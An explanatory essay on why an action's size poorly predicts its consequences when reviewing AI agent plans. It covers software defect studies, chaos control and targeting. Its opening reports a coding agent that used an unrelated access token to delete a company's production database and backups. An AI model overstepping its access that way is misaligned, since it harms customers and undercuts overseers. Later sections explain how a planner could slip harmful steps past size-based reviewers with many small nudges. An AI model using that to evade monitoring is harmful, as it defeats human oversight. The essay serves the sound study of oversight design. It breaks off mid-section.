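# Why the size of an action is a poor guide to its consequences when reviewing AI plans

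## Action size, consequences and the review of AI plans

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions such as editing files, running commands, ordering goods or steering a machine. Some of these actions do damage, so the people who deploy agents often want a plan, or its individual steps, checked before anything happens. Nobody can check every step with equal care, so reviewers commonly use an action's size to decide how closely to look. They examine a thousand-line edit or a large payment closely and glance at a short command. This works to the extent that bigger actions have bigger effects.

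*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how a single request deleted the company's production database, the one live customers depended on. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane writes that it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway the request. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that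 it could delete anything. Railway's interface required no confirmation.

The next morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, so Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that Crane had written on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

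The request was three lines long. A person making the same deletion in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API the agent used had no such delay. Railway announced on 1 May, in *Changelog #0288* (2026), that it had added one. The same three-line request would now cause an outage that the customer could reverse.

Other edits are enormous and do almost nothing. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes how Google uses a tool to rename a widely used symbol or replace an outdated idiom. The tool rewrites hundreds of thousands of references across the company's code, and most such changes have close to no effect on what the software does. In the largest series so far, engineers removed more than a billion lines in three days, mostly from an obsolete part of the repository whose contents had already moved elsewhere. Often one "global approver", who knows what pattern to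 expect, lets a tool pass every piece that fits the pattern and reads only the exceptions. Bulk edits can still be dangerous. They depend on heavy automated testing, and the committee that oversees them has rejected a few as too risky, including a plan to replace every instance of one notation for a null pointer with a newer one.

### The planner, the reviewer and the number of steps

The planner is the AI system that proposes a plan. The reviewer is the person or system that decides whether the plan, or a step in it, may go ahead. Something else then carries out the step, such as a command shell, a cloud provider, a payment service or a robot's motor controller.

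*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it. The PocketOS deletion was a decision about how to get the staging task to work, and a reviewer who had approved that goal would have had no reason to think of a deletion.

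The steps also arrive faster than people can read them. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). When asked to approve steps one at a time, users accept 97% of the prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

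A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe. Better evidence comes from an experiment in the same article, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published the numbers to argue for its own automatic check, and the testers had less to lose than a real developer because they were not working on their own code. But they had equally little to lose throughout a session, so low stakes do not easily explain the decline.

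### Four ways to measure the size of an action

Action magnitude, or size, means how large an action looks by itself, before anyone asks what it will lead to. It takes at least four forms, each with its own units and its own kind of review rule. (Apart from the line counts, the thresholds below are invented for illustration.)

For machines that move things, the size of an action is its physical force or energy. A rule for a warehouse robot might require a person to approve any movement that presses on an object with more than 100 newtons, roughly the weight of ten kilograms. The light push that starts a conveyor belt uses far less force, so the rule would not require approval for it.

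Software engineers usually measure the size of an edit in lines or files. *Small CLs* (eng-practices), from a copy of Google's guide to writing code changes, says that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a CL, or changelist, which is one proposed change. It says that 1,000 lines is usually too large and that reviewers may reject a change for its size alone. The automated review product introduced in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) similarly assigns more AI reviewers and a deeper read to large or complex changes, and a light pass to trivial ones. But the same announcement describes a one-line change to a live service that would have broken authentication, the step that establishes who a user is. Changes of that kind normally get quick approval. The tool caught the problem, and the engineer who had submitted the change said afterwards that they would have missed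 it.

A third form of limit applies to money, compute and time. A company might let an agent spend up to $500 on its own, or start any computing job shorter than an hour, and send anything larger to a manager. Such limits restrict the resources an action uses without restricting what it destroys. The PocketOS request was destructive even though it cost almost nothing to send.

The last form is statistical distance from usual behaviour. The reviewer compares the proposed action with a base policy, meaning a trusted or ordinary way of behaving. If the base policy would take action *a* with probability *p*, the surprise of *a* is −log₂ *p*. A rule might hold back any action that the base policy would take less than once in 10,000 times, which is a surprise of more than about 13.3 bits. Surprise seems less like "size" than a line count does, but it too describes the action rather than its result.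 It is also the measure with the best chance of stopping the PocketOS deletion, since agents do not often delete storage during a small repair. Its success would still have depended largely on the record behind the base policy. If scripts delete test volumes every night, deletions are ordinary, and a request to delete the production volume differs from the others only in an identifier that a reader would not recognise.

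### Consequence, proxy and gain

The consequence of an action is the difference it makes to what people care about, compared with not taking it. If *V* stands for how good or bad things turn out, then

*C*(*a*) = *V*(what happens if the agent does *a*) − *V*(what happens otherwise).

Measuring an action's consequences requires specifying what would have happened otherwise. The simplest baseline is that the agent does nothing. Another is what the agent would have done if the reviewer had refused, which at PocketOS might have been to stop and ask about the credentials. The two baselines can give different answers when doing nothing would itself cause harm, as when the step under review is an urgent security repair.

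*V* also depends on whose losses are counted. Counting only PocketOS's losses would leave out the rental businesses and the people waiting at their counters. The period matters as much. On the Saturday, the loss from the deletion was three months of records, but by the Monday it was a weekend of disruption and emergency work.

Anthropic used a rough measure of consequence when it had a model grade Claude Code sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10. The score depends on an action's reach and reversibility, not on the number of lines it changes. However, the model graded those sessions afterwards, with a record of what had happened, while a reviewer has to judge a plan before it is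 carried out.

So reviewers fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they want to know. The simplest is a size threshold, which sends an action to closer review only if its size *m*(*a*) exceeds a chosen number τ. How well this rule works depends on the gain, the change in outcome per unit of change in the action. If every action had the same gain *g*, the scale of the harm would be *g* times the size, and size would be a perfect proxy because the threshold would pick out exactly those actions whose harm exceeds *g*τ.

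Gains differ greatly in practice. A one-line change that locks 10,000 users out of a service has a gain of 10,000 users per line, while a rename that touches 10,000 lines and locks out nobody has a gain of zero. No size threshold τ can flag the one-line change without also flagging the rename, because the rename is larger.

### The two errors of a size threshold

| | Small consequence | Large consequence |
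|---|---|---|
| **Small action** (passes without close review) | Right: correcting a typo in a comment | Missed danger: the PocketOS deletion, or the one-line change that would have broken authentication |
| **Large action** (goes to close review) | Wasted review: renaming a variable across thousands of files | Right: replacing the program that handles all payments |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines the two usual error rates for a check on actions. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops or, if the check is a size threshold, sends to a reviewer unnecessarily.

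In a hypothetical working day of 1,000 steps, 10 are dangerous. Six of the dangerous steps and 90 of the harmless ones are large. If the reviewer checks only large steps, 96 steps need review. The reviewer misses the four small dangerous steps, a false-negative rate of 40%, and checks 90 of the 990 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 9%. Lowering the size threshold could catch the other four, but if one of them is a single short command, the threshold would have to be so low that nearly all 1,000 steps would need review.

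The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that reviewers do not stay equally alert all day. If so, each harmless step sent to a reviewer takes up time and makes it slightly more likely that the next dangerous one gets through.

### Why reviewers use size anyway

The main advantage of judging an action by its size is that nobody has to forecast anything. Size is also quick to measure, since a program can count changed lines in milliseconds and the price is printed on a purchase order. Two reviewers who count the same edit get the same number, which also gives them a fair idea of how long the reading will take. In ordinary software work, larger changes do contain more faults on average.

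To foresee what the PocketOS request would do, a reviewer would have had to know which volume the identifier referred to, whether customers depended on it, where the backups were stored, and whether Railway could reverse a deletion made that way. None of this was in the command, and the agent does not seem to have known it either. According to an explanation that the agent wrote afterwards, which Crane published, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's later account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the mistake is familiar. Anthropic lists misjudging the "blast radius", or how far the damage spreads, among the four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test one. Anthropic therefore instructs its automatic check to judge an action's real-world impact, not the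 surface text of the command. If an agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the check has to evaluate the whole program, however short the command that starts it, and that takes far more work than measuring the command's length.

People may also trust size too much as a guide because they tend to expect big events to have big causes. LeBoeuf and Norton (2010), in *Consequence-Cause Matching*, had 129 students read about a student whose computer crashed the day before a paper was due. In one version, the professor refused an extension and the student lost a job offer. In the other, the professor granted it and no harm followed. When asked what had caused the crash, 73% of the first group chose a worldwide virus over a badly fitted cooling fan, compared with 56% of the second, although the professor's decision had no bearing on why the computer crashed. *Balancing Causes and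 Consequences* (2010) reports the same preference for big causes in two further experiments. Spina, Ji and colleagues (2010), in *Cultural Differences in the Representativeness Heuristic*, found that the preference was stronger among Canadian than Chinese participants.

These participants reasoned from an event back to its cause, whereas a reviewer reasons from a proposed step to its effects, so it is only a plausible guess that reviewers have the same expectation. If they do, reminding them that small actions can have large results might weaken it. LeBoeuf and Norton showed some students a cartoon clip in which tiny actions in the past had huge results. Afterwards, 44% of those students blamed the virus for the costly crash, compared with 59% of students who had watched an unrelated clip. The difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

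## How well size predicts trouble in ordinary software changes

Software is a good place to test whether size predicts risk, because version control systems record how many lines each change touched and bug trackers record much of what went wrong afterwards. Researchers have compared the two for decades, and most have found that larger changes go wrong more often.

### One-line changes in a telephone switch

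Purushothaman and Perry, in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, tested an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. They used the change history of 5ESS, software that engineers had developed over two decades for a Lucent telephone switch. Their data came from one subsystem of nearly two million lines, where developers had handled 31,884 modification requests in about ten years. They combined all the changes each request made to a given file into one record, so a three-line change saved in two steps still counted as three lines. This gave them 72,258 records.

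To find the faulty changes, Purushothaman and Perry first identified bug fixes by searching the descriptions of the requests for words such as "fix", "bug", "error" and "fail". When a bug fix altered lines that an earlier request had changed, they counted the earlier change as faulty. This method can blame the wrong change, since the fix might repair a fault that was there before the earlier change. They acknowledged this problem but found no evidence of it in a sample of the data.

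Fewer than 4% of one-line changes introduced an error. The rate was about 2% for inserting a line and nearly 5% for modifying one. The error rate rose with size and reached nearly 50% for changes of more than 500 lines, so changes that large were more than ten times as likely to introduce an error as one-line changes.

The low error rate for one-line changes is a poor reason to leave them unreviewed. Purushothaman and Perry suggest that the rate in 5ESS was low partly because the project inspected its code, and they cite earlier research in which one-line changes were much riskier without proper inspection. They say developers commonly skip code inspection for such changes, and may skip testing too, because they expect little risk. They also mention a company that lost $1.6 billion because of a single-character error.

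The researchers found no credible evidence that deleting fewer than ten lines caused errors. However, their method may be unable to detect such errors, because a later fix can't change a line that has already been deleted.

About half of all changes touched fewer than ten lines, and 95% touched fewer than 50, which leaves roughly 3,600 larger ones. If half of those were faulty, that would be 1,800 faulty changes. At a fault rate of 4%, the other 68,600 or so would include about 2,700 more, which is probably an underestimate because the rate rises with size. A threshold of 50 lines would therefore have flagged the changes most likely to be faulty but missed most of the faulty ones.

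### Larger collections and limited review time

In their 2013 paper *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. They considered 14 measures of each change, including the number of files and lines it touched, its purpose and the developer's experience. In both kinds of project, the risk of a fault rose with the number of files and with the number of added lines relative to the length of the file. Their statistical model found 64% of the faulty changes on average, and about a third of its warnings were correct.

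The best evidence that size predicts faults comes from Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021). For *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, they collected 310,370 commits (changes saved in version control) from six open-source projects and built a simple model that used only the number of lines each commit added. Given one faulty and one clean commit, the model would rank the faulty one as riskier about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two deep-learning models that also used the commit's description managed about 71%, and a model using the measures from Kamei and colleagues managed 67%. The line-count model did equally well on projects it had not been trained on, while the other models' average scores fell.

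Ranking changes by predicted risk works poorly when review time is limited. Kamei and colleagues measured review effort by the number of modified lines and asked how many faulty changes a team could find with 20% of the effort needed to review everything. Reviewing changes in order of predicted risk found only 5% of the faulty ones in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, while a random order would have found 20%. This is probably because the changes ranked riskiest were large, so a few of them used up the available time. Ranking changes by predicted risk per line instead raised the figure to 35%.

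The figures from the telephone switch also suggest that reviewers see more faulty changes per line read when they review small changes. If 4% of one-line changes are faulty, a reviewer who reads 100 of them will see about four faulty ones. If 50% of 500-line changes are faulty, a reviewer has to read two of them, or 1,000 lines, to see one. The real difference is smaller, because judging a one-line change can require reading a lot of the code around it.

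### How the labels affect the result

Most of these studies identify faulty changes by tracing the lines that a later bug fix altered, which may exaggerate the link with size. A change of 1,000 lines has many more lines that a later fix might alter, even if that fix is for an unrelated fault. *ApacheJIT* (2022), which introduces a public collection of labelled commits, warns that line tracing tends to label many clean commits as faulty. The collection excludes suspected faulty commits that changed more than 100 files or 10,000 lines. Searching for keywords to find bug fixes also introduces errors. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a well-known study of programming languages in which 36% of the supposed bug fixes were false positives.

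The pattern can look different when researchers label faults differently. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied 330,343 pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed for a project. They counted a file as faulty if the next pull request to modify it fixed a bug there. The fault rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for the largest, though the overall association with size was weak. They suggest that very small pull requests may give reviewers too little context. But their label is crude, since it marks 57% of all files as faulty.

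It is also unclear how far the pattern applies to code written by AI agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that commits by the OpenHands agent added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits. Yet across three agents, it found evidence against AI commits introducing more defects than human ones. That comparison uses even coarser tracing, at the level of whole files. It also concerns agents doing ordinary programming, not planners that search for small changes with harmful effects.

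### The Prime Video study

Amazon's Prime Video blocks all software deployments, including safe ones, during major live broadcasts. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to identify the changes that needed to wait.

Their labels came from the reports Amazon's engineers write after an outage, which explain the root cause and link to the commits responsible. The researchers started with 377 reports in which engineers had identified a change as the cause, and used a language model to extract the commits. Experts then checked every link from 2024, and the researchers kept only commits with a high-confidence link to an incident. The final dataset had 149 risky commits and 2,831 safe ones. The 5% risky share matches the proportion of Prime Video's production commits that lead to such a report.

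The researchers measured 28 features of each commit, in three groups:

- volume, such as the number of lines added or deleted and the number of files changed
- code structure, such as the length of the changed files, how many functions they contain and how complex their logic is
- style and purpose, meaning violations of coding conventions and whether the commit was, for example, a repair or an adaptation

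They then ran an ablation, repeatedly training the same kind of model with some features left out. The model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

Precision is the share of flagged changes that really are risky. Recall is the share of risky changes that the model flags, so a recall of 0.8 means a false-negative rate of 20%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

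It is high only when both are high. In the table, the last two columns convert the reported rates into approximate counts.

| Features given to the model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Risky changes caught, of 149 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume only | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.565 | 91 | 77 |
| Style and purpose only | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 110 | 35 |
| Code structure only | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.809 | 116 | 20 |
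| All except code structure | 0.873 | 0.736 | 0.781 | 110 | 16 |
| All except volume | 0.888 | 0.822 | 0.848 | 122 | 15 |
| All features | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 | 117 | 9 |

An F1 of 0.565 is far better than chance. One in twenty changes was risky, so flagging every change would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.095. Flagging half the changes at random would give an F1 of about 0.091. When changes were flagged by volume alone, more than half of those flagged were risky.

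Once the model had the other features, however, volume did not improve its predictions. Removing it changed F1 from 0.846 to 0.848, which is tiny compared with the variation of about 0.07 across test rounds. A plausible explanation is that large changes tend to involve complicated files. Volume would then be a useful stand-in when a model lacks data on the files, but redundant otherwise. If so, even a one-line edit to a long, complicated file could be risky, because the risk comes from where the edit is made.

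This does not directly contradict Zeng and colleagues' strong result for line counts. They predicted ordinary bugs, most of which would never cause an outage, and the 14 measures they compared with line count did not include code complexity.

The Prime Video result has several weaknesses. The structure group includes file length, which is a kind of size, though of the file rather than the action. The researchers also averaged the measurements over all the files in a commit, so adding 50 lines to each of 20 files could look much like adding 50 lines to one, which puts volume at a disadvantage. The dataset is small, and the paper describes collecting 100 code reviews with one commit each but does not explain how these became 149 risky commits.

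The train-test split is a bigger concern. The researchers divided the commits at random instead of training on older ones and testing on newer ones, so the model may have been trained on other commits to the same files it was tested on. It could then have learned to recognise troublesome files by their length and structure. Logistic regression, a simpler model, scored only 0.145 on the same data, so the good results depend on a more flexible model, which can better exploit such patterns. Kurup and colleagues were still planning a trial during live events when they published. Their study is fairly good evidence that the volume of a change misses much of what predicts trouble, but the advantage of using structure may be smaller in practice.

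Features of the changed files also don't reveal faults that depend on the rest of the project. *KG-Commit* (2026) gives the example of a commit that moves a settings file to another folder without changing its contents. The program no longer compiles because a second file, which the commit does not touch, still refers to the old location. Neither the commit's size nor the moved file's structure would show this.

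### Frequency and severity

The chance that a change is faulty is different from the damage it does if it is. A reviewer who wants to limit harm needs both:

expected loss = probability of a fault × average damage when there is one

Almost all of the evidence above concerns how likely a change is to cause trouble, not how serious the trouble is. Kamei and colleagues gave every defect the same weight because the severity ratings in bug reports tend to be unreliable. The labels at Prime Video leave out faults too minor for an incident report, but they do not distinguish a brief interruption from an outage in the middle of a match.

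Misirli, Shihab and Kamei (2015), in *Studying high impact fix-inducing changes*, tried to separate serious faults from minor ones in six open-source projects. The number of added lines was the best indicator of both. But they defined a fault's impact by the work needed to repair it, measured in the lines, files and subsystems changed. By that definition, a worldwide outage that a developer ends by correcting one character has a low impact. The measure is uncertain even as a guide to repair work. Their example of a high-impact fault is a renamed variable in the Perl project whose "fix" changed 329 lines. According to its description, that fix moved a set of variables into a single structure, which sounds more like reorganisation than repair. The description also contains the word "fixup", which may be why the study's search counted the change as a fix.

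Other evidence suggests that a bug's severity depends little on the length of the function containing it. *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation using Source Code Metrics* (2022) found that, in one collection of bugs, functions with severe bugs and functions with mild ones did not differ significantly in length. However, it measured the length of the existing code, not the size of the change that introduced the bug.

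Companies that grade incidents usually look at who is affected. *Learning from Change* (2026) analysed 175,000 changes that one company made to its live systems in a year. About 2.4% of them triggered an incident in the top two of five priority levels. Incidents at the highest level have critical effects across the company or several parts of its business, while those at the second level affect a single part. How far the damage spreads depends partly on how the company releases the change. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) describes an organisation that released new code one region at a time, over hours or days, but could send a configuration change (a change to the software's settings) everywhere within seconds. One such change caused a global outage of several services. The study concluded that configuration changes are as risky as code changes but are often tested and released less carefully.

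A made-up example shows how much severity can matter. Suppose that in one year a team makes 1,000 one-line changes and 50 changes of more than 500 lines. If 4% of the small changes and 50% of the large ones are faulty, roughly the rates for the telephone switch, the team has 40 faulty small changes and 25 faulty large ones. A normal fault costs $2,000 to find and repair, but one of the faulty small changes locks customers out for a day and costs $1 million.

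| | One-line changes | Changes over 500 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 1,000 | 50 |
| Faulty changes | 40 | 25 |
| Total loss | 39 × $2,000 + $1,000,000 = $1,078,000 | 25 × $2,000 = $50,000 |
| Expected loss per change | $1,078 | $1,000 |

The one-line changes cause 96% of the loss, and a single fault accounts for nearly all of that. A large change is more than twelve times as likely to be faulty as a one-line change, but the expected loss per change is about the same for both.

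This depends on the assumption that only a small change causes a disaster. If one in 40 of the faulty large changes were just as costly, the expected loss from a large change would be about $13,500, and a reviewer choosing between individual changes would be right to start with the large ones. The small changes would still account for more than 60% of the total loss because there are so many of them.

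## When a small action can have only a small effect, and when it cannot

The software studies describe averages over thousands of changes. A reviewer can't use them to determine whether a particular small action is safe, because that depends on the system the action changes. If the system absorbs small changes, keeping actions below a size threshold guarantees that their effects are small. But some systems amplify small changes until they affect the whole system, and a planner that understands such a system can choose the effect.

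### A limit on what a small change can do

A simple model covers many systems. The system moves in steps, and each new state depends on the previous state and the latest action:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the action at that step, and f is the rule that turns them into the next state. For a tank of heated water, x could be the temperature and u the heater setting.

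How far a small change can spread depends on two numbers, L and M. L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states when the action is the same in both. If L is 2, two tanks whose temperatures differ by 0.1 degrees will differ by at most 0.2 degrees one step later. M is the most the next state can shift per unit of change in the action.

Suppose an agent changes one action by an amount d and leaves all later actions as they were. After one step the state has shifted by at most M × d. Each further step multiplies the shift by at most L, so after T steps

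shift ≤ M × L^(T−1) × d

If the agent changes every action by up to d, the shifts can add up, so the limit becomes M × d × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)). The table gives both limits for d = 0.01, M = 1 and T = 10.

| L | One change of 0.01 | A change of up to 0.01 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.00002 | about 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | about 5 | about 10 |

When L is 0.5, each change fades quickly, so even a million small changes could not shift the system by more than 0.02. When L is 1, changes neither fade nor grow, but they accumulate, as small withdrawals from a bank account do, so a limit on each action has to come with a limit on the total. When L is 2, one small change can have an effect about 500 times its own size within ten steps.

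A reviewer cares about harm rather than shifts in a state, so the guarantee also needs a limit on how much harm each unit of shift can do. Suppose that limit is $1,000, and the reviewer wants no single change to do more than $100 of damage at any point in the first ten steps. If L is 0.5, the worst step is the first, and the reviewer can safely pass changes of up to 0.1. If L is 2, the worst step is the tenth, and the threshold has to be about 0.0002.

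### Why the limit may be far above the real effect

A large L allows a large effect but does not guarantee one. The logistic map, a standard example in the study of chaos, shows the difference. It is the rule

x → r × x × (1 − x)

where x stays between 0 and 1 and r is an adjustable parameter between 0 and 4. With r = 2, one step can nearly double a small difference when x is close to 0 or 1, so L is 2. But as the online textbook chapter *Measuring Chaos* points out, the system soon settles at x = 0.5, where the slope of the rule is zero. If something pushes x from 0.5 to 0.51, it is only 0.0002 away from 0.5 after one step, and less than a ten-millionth away after two.

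Small changes often have only small effects on systems with regular behaviour. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) note in *Controlling Chaos* that if a system has settled into a stable cycle, a small change to one of its parameters alters the cycle only slightly, so getting much better performance requires a large change. It therefore makes sense to consider the size of an action when reviewing a plan for such a system.

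### Switches, deletions and tipping points

The guarantee also requires L and M to be finite, so it doesn't cover anything that works like a switch. Suppose a pump starts when a control signal passes 5 volts. Signals of 4.99 and 5.01 volts differ by only 0.02 volts, but the first leaves the pump off and the second turns it fully on. Signals of 4.9999 and 5.0001 volts produce the same difference in outcome from a change 100 times smaller. No finite M is large enough, because two signals on either side of 5 volts can be arbitrarily close and still produce that difference.

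Deletion commands like the one at PocketOS cause a similar problem. The loss depends on what the deleted volume contains, so no fixed limit on harm per character of the command holds in every case.

Thresholds can also lie in the state of the system or in its costs. A company with just enough cash to pay its debts can go bankrupt over one small extra bill. *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point* (2014) describes how a relatively small change in the state of a physical system near a tipping point can dramatically alter what happens next. The paper adds that using this sensitivity requires good measurements of the system and an understanding of its behaviour.

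Some systems have thresholds almost everywhere. In the handbook chapter *Controlling Chaos*, Macau and Grebogi (2008) simulate a pendulum that receives regular kicks and loses a little energy to friction. It eventually settles into one of many stable cycles. The starting points that lead to different cycles are so finely interwoven that the boundary between them has a dimension of 1.999, so it almost fills the two-dimensional space of possible starts. The settled pendulum looks stable, but a tiny change at the start could have put it in a different cycle.

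### Sensitive dependence

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within limits, but tiny differences in its state grow exponentially. This property is called sensitive dependence. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast the differences grow. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance d apart, then after t steps the distance between them is typically about

d × e^(λt)

until it is as large as the system allows. If λ is positive, the copies separate, and if it is negative, they converge. The exponent is an average over the system's usual motion, while L describes the worst single step. That is why the logistic map can have an L of 2 without being chaotic. With r = 3.9, the same map is chaotic.

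Sensitive dependence limits forecasts, as Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, explain. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, so every forecast begins with a small error, which grows until the forecast is useless. If the first error is e and the largest acceptable error is E, the forecast lasts about

ln(E/e) / λ steps

Better measurement helps little when errors grow exponentially, because the length of a useful forecast grows with the logarithm of the measurement's accuracy. If errors double at every step, an instrument that is ten times as accurate extends the forecast by only about 3.3 steps. A better forecasting model, including an AI model, can't remove an error that comes from the measurement.

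This sensitivity is popularly called the butterfly effect. It complicates impact measures because almost any action in a chaotic system eventually changes almost everything. It also makes it possible to steer the system with very little force, because a deliberate nudge grows at the same rate as a measurement error.

### Holding a chaotic system on a chosen cycle

Engineers used to avoid chaos or try to remove it by redesigning the system. Ott and colleagues showed how to use it instead. A chaotic system never exactly repeats itself, but its motion passes close to infinitely many cycles that do. It can't stay on any of them unaided because the cycles are unstable, in the way that a pencil standing on its tip is unstable. Small corrections can keep it there:

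1. The operator records the system's motion and looks for moments when it almost returns to an earlier state. Such near-returns show where the unstable cycles are.
2. The operator chooses the cycle that gives the best performance.
3. The operator estimates how quickly the system moves towards or away from the cycle in each direction, and how the cycle itself shifts after a slight change to an adjustable parameter.
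4. The operator waits until the system comes close to the cycle by itself.
5. The operator changes the parameter by just enough for the next step to land on a path that leads into the cycle.
6. The operator measures again and makes a new correction whenever noise or a small error pushes the system away.

The operator doesn't need to know the equations that govern the system. A long record of one measured variable can be enough.

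The logistic map shows how small the corrections can be. Boccaletti and colleagues use r = 3.8, which makes the map chaotic. If x is exactly 0.7368…, the next value is the same, but any small deviation grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step. If the system arrives 0.001 above this point, the operator should, according to their formula, raise r by about 0.0093, a quarter of one per cent, for one step. The next value of x is then almost exactly 0.7368…. Without the correction, the deviation would be about 200 times larger after ten steps.

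The drawback is the wait in step 4. If the operator permits only very small corrections, the system has to come very close to the cycle before the corrections can work. In a system with one variable, making the corrections a tenth as large makes the average wait about ten times as long.

The method also works on physical equipment. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists successful experiments with a magnetoelastic ribbon (a strip of metal whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field), an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

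An experiment on heart muscle used a related technique, although its electrical pulses were not tiny. According to *Controlling Chaos*, a chapter of Caltech course notes, the experimenters timed each pulse using the recent pattern of beats. Pulses at the expected regular interval did not produce a regular heartbeat. Success therefore depended on the timing of the pulses, which a reviewer could not judge from their strength.

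### Reaching a target quickly

Targeting avoids the long wait for a system to wander close to the desired state. The operator chooses a small nudge whose growing effect will carry the system there. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) introduced the method.

Bollt (1995), in *Controlling Chaos, Targeting, and Transport*, goes through an example from that paper. The logistic map starts at x = 0.4 with r = 3.9, and the operator wants to reach x = 0.8. The operator may choose any r between 3.8 and 4.0 for the first step, but then has to return it to 3.9. The range of possible positions grows as follows:

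| Step | Lowest possible x | Highest possible x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The target lies within the range at the third step, so the operator only has to find the value of r that leads to it. That value is about 3.832, a reduction of less than 2%. Without the change, x would have been about 0.70 at the third step.

A smaller nudge takes longer to grow, but not much longer. For a chaotic system whose possible states span a distance of about 1, Bollt's estimate of the number of steps before a nudge of size d can have a system-wide effect is

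ln(1/d) / λ

If differences double at each step, a nudge 1,000 times smaller needs only about ten more steps to have the same effect. Making a size threshold 1,000 times stricter would therefore delay a planner by only about ten steps.

Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) tested targeting on a more complicated system, a simulated double rotor, which has two connected rods that swing around their pivots and receive regular kicks. By slightly varying one parameter, they steered the system into a target region of diameter 10⁻⁴ in an average of 35 steps. They estimated that this would take roughly 100 billion steps without targeting.

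That estimate agrees with a general rule in Macau and Grebogi's chapter. An uncontrolled chaotic system takes on average about (1/ε)^D steps to reach a region of width ε, where D is the dimension of its motion. The double rotor's motion has a dimension of 2.8, so for ε = 10⁻⁴ it would take about 10¹¹ steps. With targeting, the time typically grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. In other tests on the double rotor, targeting moved the system between selected states in as few as 12 steps on average, while an uncontrolled system typically needed 10,000 or more.

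These short journeys took a lot of preparation. Bollt describes how Kostelich and colleagues built a library of 500 paths, each 20 steps long, that led to the target directly or through other paths. The system wandered until it came close to one of the 10,000 points on these paths, and small corrections then kept it on the path. It could reach the target from any of those points within 60 steps.

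In *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992), Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues reported the first laboratory demonstration of targeting, which used a magnetoelastic ribbon. According to Bollt, targeting reduced the typical journey from 500 steps to an average of 20.

Later researchers included the size limit in the calculation. *Optimal targeting of nonlinear chaotic systems using a novel evolutionary computing strategy* (2016) limits the size of each nudge and uses an optimisation program to search for the series of permitted nudges that brings the system closest to the target. Every nudge in such a plan would pass a review that used the same limit as its threshold.

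### The ISEE-3 spacecraft

NASA used the same sensitivity to send an old spacecraft to a comet. The spacecraft, ISEE-3, had launched in 1978 to study the solar wind from an orbit around a point between the Earth and the Sun. It finished that work in 1981 with only a little fuel left. Comet Giacobini-Zinner was due in 1985, and a new probe would have been expensive, so a group led by the NASA scientist Robert Farquhar worked out how ISEE-3 could reach the comet instead.

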